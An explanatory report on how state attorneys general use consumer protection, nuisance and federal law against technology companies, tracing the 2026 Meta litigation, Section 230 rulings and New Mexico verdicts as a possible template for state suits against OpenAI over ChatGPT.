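# The Meta settlement as a template for state lawsuits against OpenAI

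## What can a state attorney general do under consumer protection law?

On 26 August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to settle claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories that its platforms harmed young people and that it misled the public about the danger. On 14 October eight of those states sued OpenAI over its chatbot, ChatGPT, which raises the question of whether the Meta case is a model for the new one.

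The eight states suing OpenAI are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists all eight among the settling states. The Meta case and the OpenAI cases rest mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, enforces these laws by suing in the state's name.

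Most of these statutes date from the 1970s and 1980s. Congress had outlawed unfair or deceptive practices nationally in 1938, but it left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and most states had no agency responsible for pursuing consumer fraud. The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018), a survey of all fifty states, counts 45 with broad bans on deception and 39 with broad bans on unfair or unconscionable conduct, enforceable by consumers as well as the state. Broad wording is useful because a list of specific banned practices goes out of date. West Virginia's one-sentence ban, in the West Virginia Legislature's *Unlawful acts or practices*, dates from 1974, but nothing in it limits it to products that existed then. Apparently no two states have identical laws, according to *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws*, so suits in eight states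 over similar facts can be judged by eight somewhat different tests.

### How a case proceeds

Attorneys general often put pressure on companies before suing them. In December 2025, Iowa's attorney general joined a bipartisan letter demanding stronger chatbot safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Such a letter isn't legally binding, but a subpoena orders a company to produce documents or answer questions, and in many states the attorney general can issue one while still deciding whether to sue. The Iowa Code's *Enforcement* section includes subpoenas among the attorney general's powers.

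If the investigation turns up enough evidence, the state files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts, the laws the company broke and the orders the state wants. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, ahead of the eight, in a complaint of more than 80 pages that brings ten counts against five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law gives the state no claim even if every allegation is true.

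A claim that survives goes to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. The state can then compare a company's public statements with its private ones. For example, at the Meta trial, former insider Arturo Béjar testified that internal studies found young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company publicly acknowledged, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*. The trial opened on 18 August and ended in a settlement in its second week.

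States differ on whether a judge or a jury decides the cases that do reach a verdict. Under Iowa's statute, a judge decides alone. The Iowa Supreme Court refused a jury to a seller of stem cell therapies in *State of Iowa, ex rel. Attorney General of Iowa v. Travis Autor* (on FindLaw), reasoning that such an action centers on injunctions, which judges have always handled. In Kansas, a judge decides whether conduct was unconscionable and a jury decides whether it was deceptive, according to the case notes in the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Unconscionable acts and practices*.

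### Deception and unfairness

A deception claim has three elements. The company must have said, omitted or done something in connection with selling or advertising a product, that conduct must have been capable of misleading consumers, and the point at issue must have been material, meaning that it would matter to someone deciding whether to buy or use the product. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Consumer frauds*, a practice is deceptive if it has the "tendency or capacity" to mislead a substantial number of people, so the state does not need a victim to testify. Iowa also requires a seller that advertises what its product can do to show that it had a reasonable basis for the claim when it made it, a burden that normally falls on the plaintiff.

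Suppose a company advertises that its baby monitor "always" sounds an alarm when an infant stops breathing, but its own tests show that the alarm fails one time in five. The company made the statement to sell the product, and it could mislead parents about something that matters greatly to them. The state has a deception claim even if no infant has been harmed.

An unfairness claim does not require a false statement. Under the Iowa statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid and that its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The federal test is much the same, and the Arizona Legislature's *Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions* allows the state's courts to use FTC interpretations as a guide. Suppose the monitor works perfectly but switches itself off as soon as a monthly payment fails, even at night, and the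 company states this plainly in its terms. A state could still argue that the possible injury is grave, that a sleeping parent cannot avoid it, and that the benefit of collecting a few dollars promptly does not outweigh it.

Kansas uses the older word "unconscionable" and gives judges a list of circumstances to weigh, though they may also consider others. One is whether the supplier took advantage of a consumer who could not reasonably protect their own interests because of infirmity, ignorance, illiteracy or a "similar factor". Another is whether the supplier gave a misleading opinion that the consumer would probably trust and act on.

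Iowa and Arizona forbid certain practices whether or not they have misled or damaged anyone. The Kansas Statutes' *Deceptive acts and practices* (2012) has a similar clause for deception. According to the National Consumer Law Center's state-by-state appendix, courts in Arizona have held in several attorney general cases that the state does not have to prove reliance, that is, that a consumer acted on the false statement. These clauses help less with unfairness, at least on a plain reading of the Iowa text, because its definition of unfairness includes injury. The state does not have to name a victim, but it still has to show that the practice injures people.

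The exceptions among the eight mostly concern the company's state of mind:

- In Iowa and Arizona, a claim that a company concealed or omitted a material fact requires proof that it intended others to rely on the omission. Iowa also withdraws, for these claims, its general rule that the state need not prove reliance, damages or intent to win an injunction or reimbursement.
- Kansas requires knowledge, or reason to know, for many of the false statements on its list, and willfulness for omissions.
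- Arkansas requires intent or knowledge for some of its specific prohibitions.

The National Consumer Law Center points out that Kansas and Arkansas each keep a broad ban that does not require proof of intent, so either state may still have a claim if it cannot prove intent. But a state generally has more to prove when it alleges that a company hid a risk than when it alleges that the company misstated it, and internal documents are the obvious place to look for that additional proof.

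Private plaintiffs face restrictions that do not apply to an attorney general. As of 2018, consumers in Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia could sue under their states' consumer protection statutes only if they had lost money or property. Nebraska made them prove an effect on the public at large, Arkansas made them prove reliance, and Arkansas and Montana barred most or all consumer class actions. A parent who claims that a free product harmed a child's mental health would have trouble with several of these rules.

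### What a court can order

The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Each remedy has its own rules.

A civil penalty is a sum that the company owes the state for each violation, up to a statutory maximum, regardless of what consumers lost. The maximum is $40,000 in Iowa, $10,000 in Arkansas, and $10,000 in Arizona for willful violations. Kansas also allows $10,000, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Civil penalties*. Much of the dispute over money in these cases is about how to count violations. Iowa does not treat a course of conduct as many violations merely because the company repeated it to many people, so one misleading campaign seen by a million Iowans might count once. Kansas counts a continuing practice that is not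 tied to a particular transaction as a new violation every day, for a maximum of $3.65 million a year. If a court could count 100,000 consumers separately at $10,000 each, the maximum would be $1 billion.

An injunction is an order to stop a practice, and sometimes to take steps that keep it from returning. In the stem cell case, Iowa asked for "fencing in" provisions, which cover more than the exact misconduct so that a defendant cannot resume it in a slightly different form. If a defendant intentionally violates an injunction, Iowa courts can add a penalty of up to $5,000 for each day of the violation. Kansas courts can add up to $20,000 for each willful violation.

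Restitution returns the money consumers lost to an unlawful practice. If Iowa cannot find those consumers with reasonable effort, or if repaying them would cost more than it is worth, a court can instead order disgorgement, which sends the money to the state. Neither remedy recovers much money when the product was free.

States can add claims outside their consumer protection statutes. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety, and the usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to repair its effects. Product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for injuries that a defective product causes, and strict liability applies even if the manufacturer was careful. Florida's suit against OpenAI combines consumer protection and public nuisance claims, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues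 OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). It also includes negligence and strict liability claims, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. These additional claims can cover harms that have little to do with a sale, but they raise questions of defect and causation that a deception claim can largely avoid.

Most large cases end in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. If the company breaks it, the state can go straight back to the judge, who can hold the company in contempt. The Meta settlement takes this form and still needed the judge's approval when the states announced it. Because both sides agree to the terms, a consent judgment can require more than the court could have ordered after a trial, as the US Supreme Court accepted for federal courts in 1986. It is also poor precedent because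 it rests on agreement, so it binds the company that signed it without establishing what the law requires of anyone else.

### Three pieces of federal law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children, and to general services whose operators actually know that a user is under 13. State attorneys general can enforce it, but only in federal court. The states' case against Meta included a COPPA claim as well as state-law claims.

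The other two are defenses. Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content someone else provided. If one user defames another on a social network, the victim can sue the author but generally not the network. The protection does not cover content the service creates, even in part.

A company may argue that the First Amendment bars the state's claim because it would penalize protected expression, either the company's own words or its choices about what to show people. The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising, so ordinary deception claims usually survive this defense. In 1989, for example, a federal court rejected a First Amendment challenge to Kansas's use of its consumer protection act against a direct-mail business.

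### Why states sue together

A case against a large technology company requires years of discovery and many expert witnesses, more than most attorneys general can pay for alone. States that work together share the cost and have more bargaining power. A company that settles with one state can expect claims from others, so it will pay far more, and change its practices far more, to settle with nearly all of them at once.

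The older model is the states' litigation against cigarette makers, and Ruwitch notes that people have compared the wave of suits against social media companies to it. Mississippi sued first, in 1994, and other states followed, largely to recover what they had spent on medical care for smokers. Many added consumer protection claims. Four states settled early and separately. In November 1998 the other 46, with the District of Columbia and five territories, signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that, in amounts that rise and fall with cigarette sales. The states could spend the money however they liked.

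The agreement also barred the companies from aiming their marketing at young people, using cartoon characters, advertising on billboards or public transport, putting brand names on clothing, or paying to have cigarettes appear in films. They had to shut down the industry's lobbying and research bodies and open their internal documents to the public. Nearly all of these terms concerned how the companies sold and defended cigarettes, and none changed the cigarette itself. The Meta settlement does change the product, with default limits on when and for how long minors can use it.

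## What did the states accuse Meta of, and which claims survived?

The states accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young people, of designing the apps so that minors would use them compulsively, and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. All three accusations reached a federal trial in August 2026. The deception claims were the strongest, having survived almost three years of motions nearly intact. Section 230 had barred the states from basing their unfairness claims on most of the design features they challenged. The claim about children's data depended on whether COPPA applied to Meta, which the judge left to the jury.

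### The investigation and the complaints

In 2021 the Massachusetts attorney general's office helped lead a bipartisan, nationwide investigation of Instagram's effects on young people (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes*, 2026). The main lawsuits were filed on 24 October 2023. Thirty-three states sued Meta together in federal court in California, including Arizona, Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia, five of the eight states now suing OpenAI. Florida filed its own complaint in the same court. Massachusetts sued in its own state court that day. The District of Columbia, New Mexico, Utah and Vermont also brought their cases in their own courts.

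A state that sued in its own courts gave up its COPPA claim, which only federal courts can hear. But state courts, unlike federal trial judges in California, don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) on what Section 230 means.

The federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, who was already handling hundreds of suits by families and school districts against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The joint complaint ran to 217 pages and 54 counts. Her October 2024 ruling on Meta's motion to dismiss, published on FindLaw as *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, summarizes the complaint at length.

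On deception, the states alleged that Meta knew from its own research that its apps were harming young users and told the public otherwise. They set public statements against internal documents:

- **Harm to teens.** Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in May 2021 that its negative effect on teens was "quite small". A Meta document from March 2019 had put the average net effect of the company's platforms on users at "slightly negative".
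- **Bullying.** Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2021 only 0.05 to 0.06 percent of views on Instagram were of content that broke its bullying rules. In an internal survey from the same period, 28.3 percent of users said they had witnessed bullying there in the past week.
- **Like counts.** In 2020 Meta tested hiding the number of likes on posts, an experiment it called Project Daisy. Mosseri later said the result was "neutral". Internally, researchers had found that hiding the counts reduced negative social comparison, and they pushed to make it the default for teens. Meta also expected the change to cost it revenue.
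- **Children under 13.** Meta said it did not allow them on Instagram. In an internal document from 2018, employees admitted doing "very little" to keep them off.

Some of these examples are more damaging than others. "Quite small" and "slightly negative" do not clearly contradict each other. The two bullying figures can also both be right, because at a rate of 0.05 percent, someone who sees 2,000 posts a week would see one violating post on average. The states objected that Meta published the reassuring figure and withheld the alarming one. Project Daisy looks like the strongest of the four examples for the states, because Mosseri was describing the result of an experiment and Meta's own researchers had described it differently.

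The unfairness claims were about the design of Meta's apps. Meta earns its money from advertising, so the longer people stay, the more ads it can show them and the more data it has for targeting. The states alleged that Meta therefore filled its apps with features it knew young people had trouble resisting. They compared its recommendation algorithms, which mix rewarding and dull posts in an unpredictable order, to slot machines. They also alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, vetoed a permanent ban on filters that imitate plastic surgery after nearly all the outside experts Meta consulted had agreed that the filters were harmful.

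For the COPPA claim, the states cited evidence that Meta knew it had users under 13. A report to Zuckerberg estimated that 4 million children under 13 were on Instagram in the United States in 2015, about 30 percent of Americans aged 10 to 12. In one case, a mother reported her 12-year-old daughter's four accounts, and Meta left them up because its staff "couldn't tell for sure" how old the girl was.

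### Section 230 and the design features

The states accepted that Section 230 applies to lawsuits by attorneys general as well as by private plaintiffs, but disputed what it covers. Courts in the Ninth Circuit look at the duty a plaintiff wants to impose on the company. If the company could meet that duty only by monitoring, removing or rearranging what its users post, the claim treats the company as a publisher and Section 230 bars it.

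Gonzalez Rogers had applied this test feature by feature to the families' product liability claims in 2023, and she did the same with the states' unfairness claims.

| Feature | The states' objection | Did the unfairness claim survive? | The judge's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No natural stopping point | No | A fix would require Meta to publish less third-party content |
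| Disappearing posts | They exploit teens' fear of missing out | No | How long to publish something is an editorial decision |
| Notifications | They pull users back at any hour | No | They alert users to third-party content |
| Like counts | They encourage social comparison | No | A total is a neutral way to display other users' reactions |
| Recommendation algorithms | Unpredictable rewards keep teens hooked | No | Publishers decide what to show, when and to whom |
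| Appearance filters | They promote eating disorders and poor body image | Yes | Seeing their own altered face can harm children even if they never post it |
| Time-limit tools | Users can dismiss the reminders with a tap | Yes | Meta could fix them without touching anyone's posts |
| Multiple accounts | Teens with several accounts see more harmful content | Yes, for the time being | The feature is not only about publishing, and it could help teens get around time limits |

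The states lost on the features that matter most to how the apps work. They tried to save the claim about algorithms by arguing that the harm did not depend on what the algorithms showed. For example, a feed of harmless cat videos can still keep a 14-year-old up until two in the morning. This argument hurt their case because they had described the algorithms as "content-neutral" tools for distributing other people's posts, which keep their protection under Ninth Circuit precedent. Gonzalez Rogers added that the states had not explained how Meta could make the algorithms safer without changing its decisions about what to publish to whom.

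The states had a similar problem with like counts. They said Meta knew from Project Daisy that the totals were harmful but made them hard to hide. The judge compared the totals to Yelp's star ratings, which the Ninth Circuit had already treated as a neutral summary of what users think, and what Meta knew did not change that analysis.

For the remaining features, Meta argued that the states had not described an unfair practice. Its best argument was that users could avoid the harm. In two Illinois cases about casino-style games, judges had ruled that players who lost money could have chosen another pastime. Gonzalez Rogers replied that those cases did not involve minors, who may not have a free and informed choice about a product designed to be hard to stop using. She also accepted that an injury can be substantial without costing anyone money, since doctors can diagnose an eating disorder.

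Kansas's unfairness claim had to meet an additional requirement, because the state's supreme court requires some deceptive or oppressive conduct before a practice counts as unconscionable. Gonzalez Rogers found that the state's deception allegations were enough, so the unfairness claim survived only because the deception claim survived.

### Why the deception claims fared better

Section 230 covers only what other people say, so it does not protect Meta's own statements, such as Mosseri telling reporters that Instagram's effect on teens was small. Meta did not ask the judge to use Section 230 to dismiss the claims that it had made false statements.

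Meta did ask the judge to dismiss the claims that it had failed to warn users about the risks. Those were harder to decide because the Ninth Circuit had ruled both ways in such cases. In one, families sued the maker of Yolo, an app for anonymous questions, for not warning teenagers that anonymity led to bullying. The court ruled that Section 230 barred the claim because the families were really complaining about the company's failure to moderate the bullies' messages. In the other, the owner of a modeling site had learned from an outside source that two men were using the site to find women to rape. The court let the claim go ahead because the owner could have warned the women without editing any posts.

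Gonzalez Rogers was skeptical of the states' version but let it proceed. She noted that no court in the parallel social media cases had ruled that Section 230 bars such claims in general. Judges in California, New Mexico, Utah, Vermont and the District of Columbia had let cases against Meta continue, and an Arkansas judge had done the same in that state's suit against TikTok. Her decision made the protected features relevant to the case again. States could argue that Meta knew infinite scroll was addictive and didn't disclose it, even though they could not argue that the feature itself was unfair.

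Meta had four other objections to the deception claims:

- It called its statements about safety puffery, the vague praise that no reasonable customer takes as fact. The judge agreed that "safe and supportive community" proves little by itself. But puffery can become deceptive when the speaker knows facts that contradict it, and she refused to judge each statement in isolation from the rest of the alleged campaign.
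- It said the states had not explained precisely enough why some statements were false. She found that they had generally given the time, place, speaker and content, and that Meta was mostly disputing the facts.
- It said some statements were not material, including Zuckerberg's denial to Congress that his teams had goals of increasing the time people spend on its apps. She left that question for later, since materiality usually depends on the evidence.
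- It said the First Amendment protected its executives' testimony to Congress, because the right to petition the government covers lobbying. She replied that Meta had offered no evidence that it was asking Congress for anything.

The first of these probably mattered most. A state needs only one actionable statement for its deception claim to survive, and companies that talk about safety for years make many of them.

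Meta also argued that many of the statutes did not apply because Facebook and Instagram are free. Kansas law, for example, covers transactions "for value", and the laws of Idaho and Nebraska cover "trade or commerce". Gonzalez Rogers ruled that users get access in exchange for their personal data and attention, which Meta sells to advertisers. An Indiana appeals court had reached the same conclusion about TikTok a few weeks earlier. Gonzalez Rogers also left open the possibility of restitution, on the theory that users might recover the lost value of their data.

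### Massachusetts reads Section 230 more narrowly

The Massachusetts suit challenged many of the same features, including infinite scroll, autoplay, disappearing posts and the roughly forty types of notification that Instagram turns on by default. On 10 April 2026 the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, allowed the whole suit to proceed. Justice Wendlandt wrote in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 barred none of the four counts, which covered unfair design, deception about safety, the treatment of under-13s and public nuisance.

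Meta and Massachusetts disagreed about what it means to treat a company "as the publisher" of someone else's information. Meta said the phrase covers any claim about a publisher's decisions, such as what to show, to whom and for how long. Massachusetts said Congress had borrowed the phrase from defamation law, under which a newspaper that prints a libelous letter is liable as its publisher because of what the letter says.

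The court took the state's side, partly because of the history of Section 230. In 1995 a New York judge had held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for a user's defamatory post because the company moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year to overturn that result. The court concluded that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it blames the company for distributing material and the harm comes from what the material says. Massachusetts instead alleged that Instagram's features themselves kept teens on the app, whatever the posts contained.

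The two courts agreed that the features were publishing tools but disagreed about whether Section 230 barred the claims. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that a feature that does harm regardless of content is a neutral publishing tool, which Section 230 protects. The Massachusetts justices reasoned that a claim that does not depend on content does not hold Meta responsible for other people's speech, so Section 230 does not apply. She also thought that fixing infinite scroll would mean publishing less third-party content, while the justices saw no sign that a fix would require changes to anything users post. In a footnote, they wrote that her reasoning had not persuaded them because she did not appear to have considered the phrase's common-law origins or the legislative history.

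Both readings have awkward consequences. Under her reading, a company can defend almost any habit-forming design as long as its users supply the content. Under theirs, a plaintiff can avoid Section 230 by blaming the feed instead of the posts, even though the two are hard to separate. As Meta pointed out, its features could not addict anyone without something to look at. The law professor Eric Goldman argued in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits the statute in Massachusetts and perhaps eliminates it there.

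"Eliminates" seems too strong. The justices reviewed many earlier cases, about terrorist propaganda, drug sales and sexual messages to children, and accepted that Section 230 applied in them because the harm came from what users communicated. Under that reasoning, Meta would presumably also have had a defense at trial against any injury that came from particular posts, such as ones promoting eating disorders.

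The deception claims needed much less analysis because they concerned Meta's own statements, so Section 230 did not cover them. Massachusetts also said that it was not bringing a failure-to-warn claim, so the court did not have to address the question that had troubled Gonzalez Rogers. The justices did not consider Meta's other defenses. Meta asked the US Supreme Court for more time to seek review, but the August settlement was designed to end the case.

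A Nevada judge also sided with the state on deception that summer. The judge issued a preliminary injunction after finding it reasonably likely that Meta had misled people about the safety of encrypted messages on Messenger, according to *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (Nevada Attorney General's Office, 2026). Meta allegedly knew that encryption could put children at risk and did not disclose it.

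### The last rulings before trial

At summary judgment, a plaintiff can no longer rely on allegations and needs evidence on which a reasonable jury could find in its favor. Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the case at that stage. The states asked for judgment on certain elements of their deception and COPPA claims, according to the opening of the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

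The judge ruled on 29 June 2026 and sent nearly the whole case to the jury. She found real disputes over whether the apps were addictive, whether Meta had falsely denied designing them to be addictive, and whether it had aimed them at least partly at children, according to The Next Web's *Judge clears states to try claim that Meta hooked children on Facebook*. Reuters' *USA: Federal judge allows social media addiction test trial to proceed* (2026) reported that the deception, unfairness and COPPA claims of 29 states could go to trial.

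The states won outright on one point. Meta had not notified parents that it was collecting their children's data, obtained their consent or let them review the data, according to MLex's *Meta failed to give parental notice of data collection from children* (2026). The win was limited because the jury still had to decide whether COPPA applied to Meta at all, as the Daily Journal's *Judge finds Meta violated child privacy law but leaves key COPPA question* explained. In 2024 Meta had conceded that the states adequately alleged that it knew it had users under 13, but only for the purposes of a motion then before the court. Gonzalez Rogers also helped the states that year by holding that child-oriented posts by users can count as evidence that a service is directed to children.

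Meta had meanwhile appealed her 2024 ruling on Section 230. Defendants normally have to wait for a final judgment to appeal, but there is an exception for rights that would be lost if the case went to trial. EFF, a digital rights group, explains that government officials claiming qualified immunity, for example, can use the exception because the public has an interest in sparing them the lawsuit altogether. Meta argued that the exception also applies to Section 230, which provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law.

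The Ninth Circuit disagreed on 10 August, two days before jury selection. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued. She noted that Congress says so clearly when it wants to grant that kind of immunity, as it has in other statutes. In April, the Massachusetts court had read the statute's words about causes of action as granting immunity from suit. The justices reasoned that those words must add something, because the statute separately provides that "no liability may be imposed".

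Massachusetts allowed Meta an immediate appeal, which Meta then lost. The Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta had no right to an immediate appeal, but it also dismissed the cross-appeals by the states and other plaintiffs, which left in place the parts of the 2024 order that favored Meta. The Ninth Circuit's decision removes a way for future defendants in the western states to delay a trial.

Four states were to go first at the August trial, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). Meta settled before there was a verdict to appeal, so the Ninth Circuit never decided in the states' case whether Gonzalez Rogers was right about which features Section 230 protects.

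## What did the trials against Meta decide?

Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026. A third trial, in Oakland, ended in a settlement before the jury reached a verdict. Only the New Mexico jury decided a state's claims under a consumer protection law. A private plaintiff brought the Los Angeles case and had to prove that the apps had harmed her, whereas New Mexico did not have to prove that they had harmed any particular person.

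### New Mexico: the jury's verdict

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. His case was largely about sexual exploitation, while the multistate suit was about compulsive use. His team posed as children on social media and documented the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded, according to Fortune (2026). In one test, Meta failed to disable the account of a fictional mother who had offered her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial*.

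The state also had Meta's internal documents, several of which appear in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In June 2019, employees studying inappropriate contact with children found that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020, an employee wrote that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80 percent of the adult-minor connections that broke the rules. According to a presentation from August 2022, 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use.

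These documents help show what Meta knew. To prove deception, the state also had to show that Meta had told the public something different. It argued that Meta's assurances about teen safety did not match the company's own research. Meta published regular reports on how much rule-breaking content people saw, but a state expert testified that the reports measured how well Meta detected problems rather than how often teenagers ran into them.

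Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, told the jury that the state had to prove Meta intentionally lied, and that the company's safety work showed it had not. After deliberating for a day, the jury found that Meta had willfully engaged in unfair or deceptive practices and, on a separate count, in unconscionable ones (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*).

### How the jury arrived at $375 million

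New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, so the total depended mostly on the number of violations. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. The jury found 37,500 violations on each of the two counts.

The state wanted the jury to count every teenage user in New Mexico, which it estimated at 208,700. It also offered a smaller calculation that started from 21 percent of them, or about 43,800. The jury's figure was 18 percent. According to Newsday, juror Linda Payton said that the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers but that she thought each child was worth the maximum.

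The jury seems to have included the same 37,500 people under both counts, so the 75,000 violations probably don't represent 75,000 different teenagers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the violations as instances of young people relying on Meta's deceptive claims, which fits the judge's instruction.

The instruction also made the jury consider reliance, although a state can usually win a deception claim without proving it. The jury could count a violation only for a teenager who would have stayed off the apps with better information, so it had to estimate how many such teenagers there were.

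A few months later, another New Mexico jury counted violations very differently in a separate case about Facebook's promises on privacy, misinformation and hate speech. It found about 43.9 million violations, roughly 21 for every resident of the state, so it cannot have counted one per person. In October, Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the conduct justified the maximum penalty for each violation but then cut the total to $25 billion, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

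| Calculation | Violations | Per violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety case: the state's request | 208,700 users × 2 counts | $5,000 | $2.09 billion |
| Child safety case: the verdict | 37,500 × 2 counts | $5,000 | $375 million |
| Privacy case: the maximum | About 43.9 million | $5,000 | $219.5 billion |
| Privacy case: the judge's order | About 43.9 million | About $570 | $25 billion |

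Both cases involved the same statute and the same $5,000 cap per violation, but the maximum penalty in the privacy case was 585 times the child safety penalty, entirely because of the number of violations.

The larger award may be reduced or overturned. Meta argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw, relied on or suffered from the statements. It also argued that a huge fine would violate the state and federal constitutions, and asked for a limit of $3.45 billion. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that Torrez said Meta had signaled it would appeal, and that legal experts thought the company had a strong basis for seeking a reduction.

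### New Mexico: the nuisance ruling

In the child safety case, the jury decided only the consumer protection claims. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim himself in May. On 6 August he ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million.

Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a court can order the factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but cannot demolish it or take over production. Biedscheid agreed and described the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertising as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution, which spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

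This claim required proof of causation across the whole state. The most specific evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, who analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and adjusted for other influences on their mental health. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such problems. Biedscheid thought the experts had excluded too much relevant evidence.

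One weakness of Ward's estimate is that a survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spend more time on social media. On that question, the psychologist Jean Twenge testified for the state that most studies that follow teenagers over time, and experiments in which people cut back on social media, point to it as a cause of depression.

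The estimate also covers all social media, and Meta's apps are not the most popular. In a 2024 Pew survey, 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57 percent used TikTok and 50 percent used Instagram. Biedscheid answered that Meta only had to be a substantial contributor to the nuisance, but he took Meta's market share into account when he set the amount of money.

The March verdict also helped the state's nuisance claim. A nuisance has to be unreasonable, and Biedscheid treated the 75,000 violations as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable.

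The $567 million goes into a fund to repair the harm. Of that, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million is for mental health screening. The rest is for prevention, referrals and administration. The state had proposed a 15-year program, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer one would treat harms that do not exist yet.

### What Meta has to change in New Mexico

Biedscheid also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 in New Mexico, to last five years:

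- **Time.** Meta must limit them to 90 hours a month across the two apps, or about three hours a day.
- **Notifications.** It must stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, though it can make exceptions for messages from people they know and for urgent alerts.
- **Like counts.** It must hide them unless a parent agrees to show them.
- **Strangers.** It cannot recommend minors' accounts to adults they are not connected to, or let those adults message them.
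- **Age.** It must ask for proof of age from users it predicts are under 13, and mark their accounts for deletion if they do not provide it within 30 days.
- **Warnings.** It must show minors a banner at least once a week with links to safety information, and the state gets to edit and approve the banner.

Biedscheid agreed that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms contribute to addictive use, but he denied the state's request to make Meta change them. The changes would affect how Meta presents other people's posts, which raised problems under Section 230 and the First Amendment. They would also put Meta at a disadvantage to TikTok and YouTube, which he had no power over.

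According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher, and Biedscheid ruled that Section 230 did not block the nuisance claim. The statute still limited what he could order, and he protected many of the same features as Gonzalez Rogers. The main difference is that he considered notifications and like counts separate enough from content to regulate, and she did not.

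COPPA also limited what the judge could order. He called age verification the key to making the apps safe, but concluded that he could not order Meta to collect personal data from children under 13, even to find out their ages. He also refused to appoint an independent monitor, because the state had not clearly explained what the monitor would measure.

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its AI chatbots, and to prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss a sexual or romantic interaction with a minor. An expert on child exploitation had testified about how people could misuse the chatbots in these ways. Meta was surprised that users did not follow its instructions, but Biedscheid was unimpressed because the company had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get around its safety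 tools.

The chatbot terms cover romance and sex, but not a teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot or conversations about self-harm. Biedscheid explained them in three short paragraphs and did not consider whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Other states can cite his order as an example of what a court has imposed, but it contains little legal reasoning they can use. Torrez said the national settlement does not include a similar ban (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

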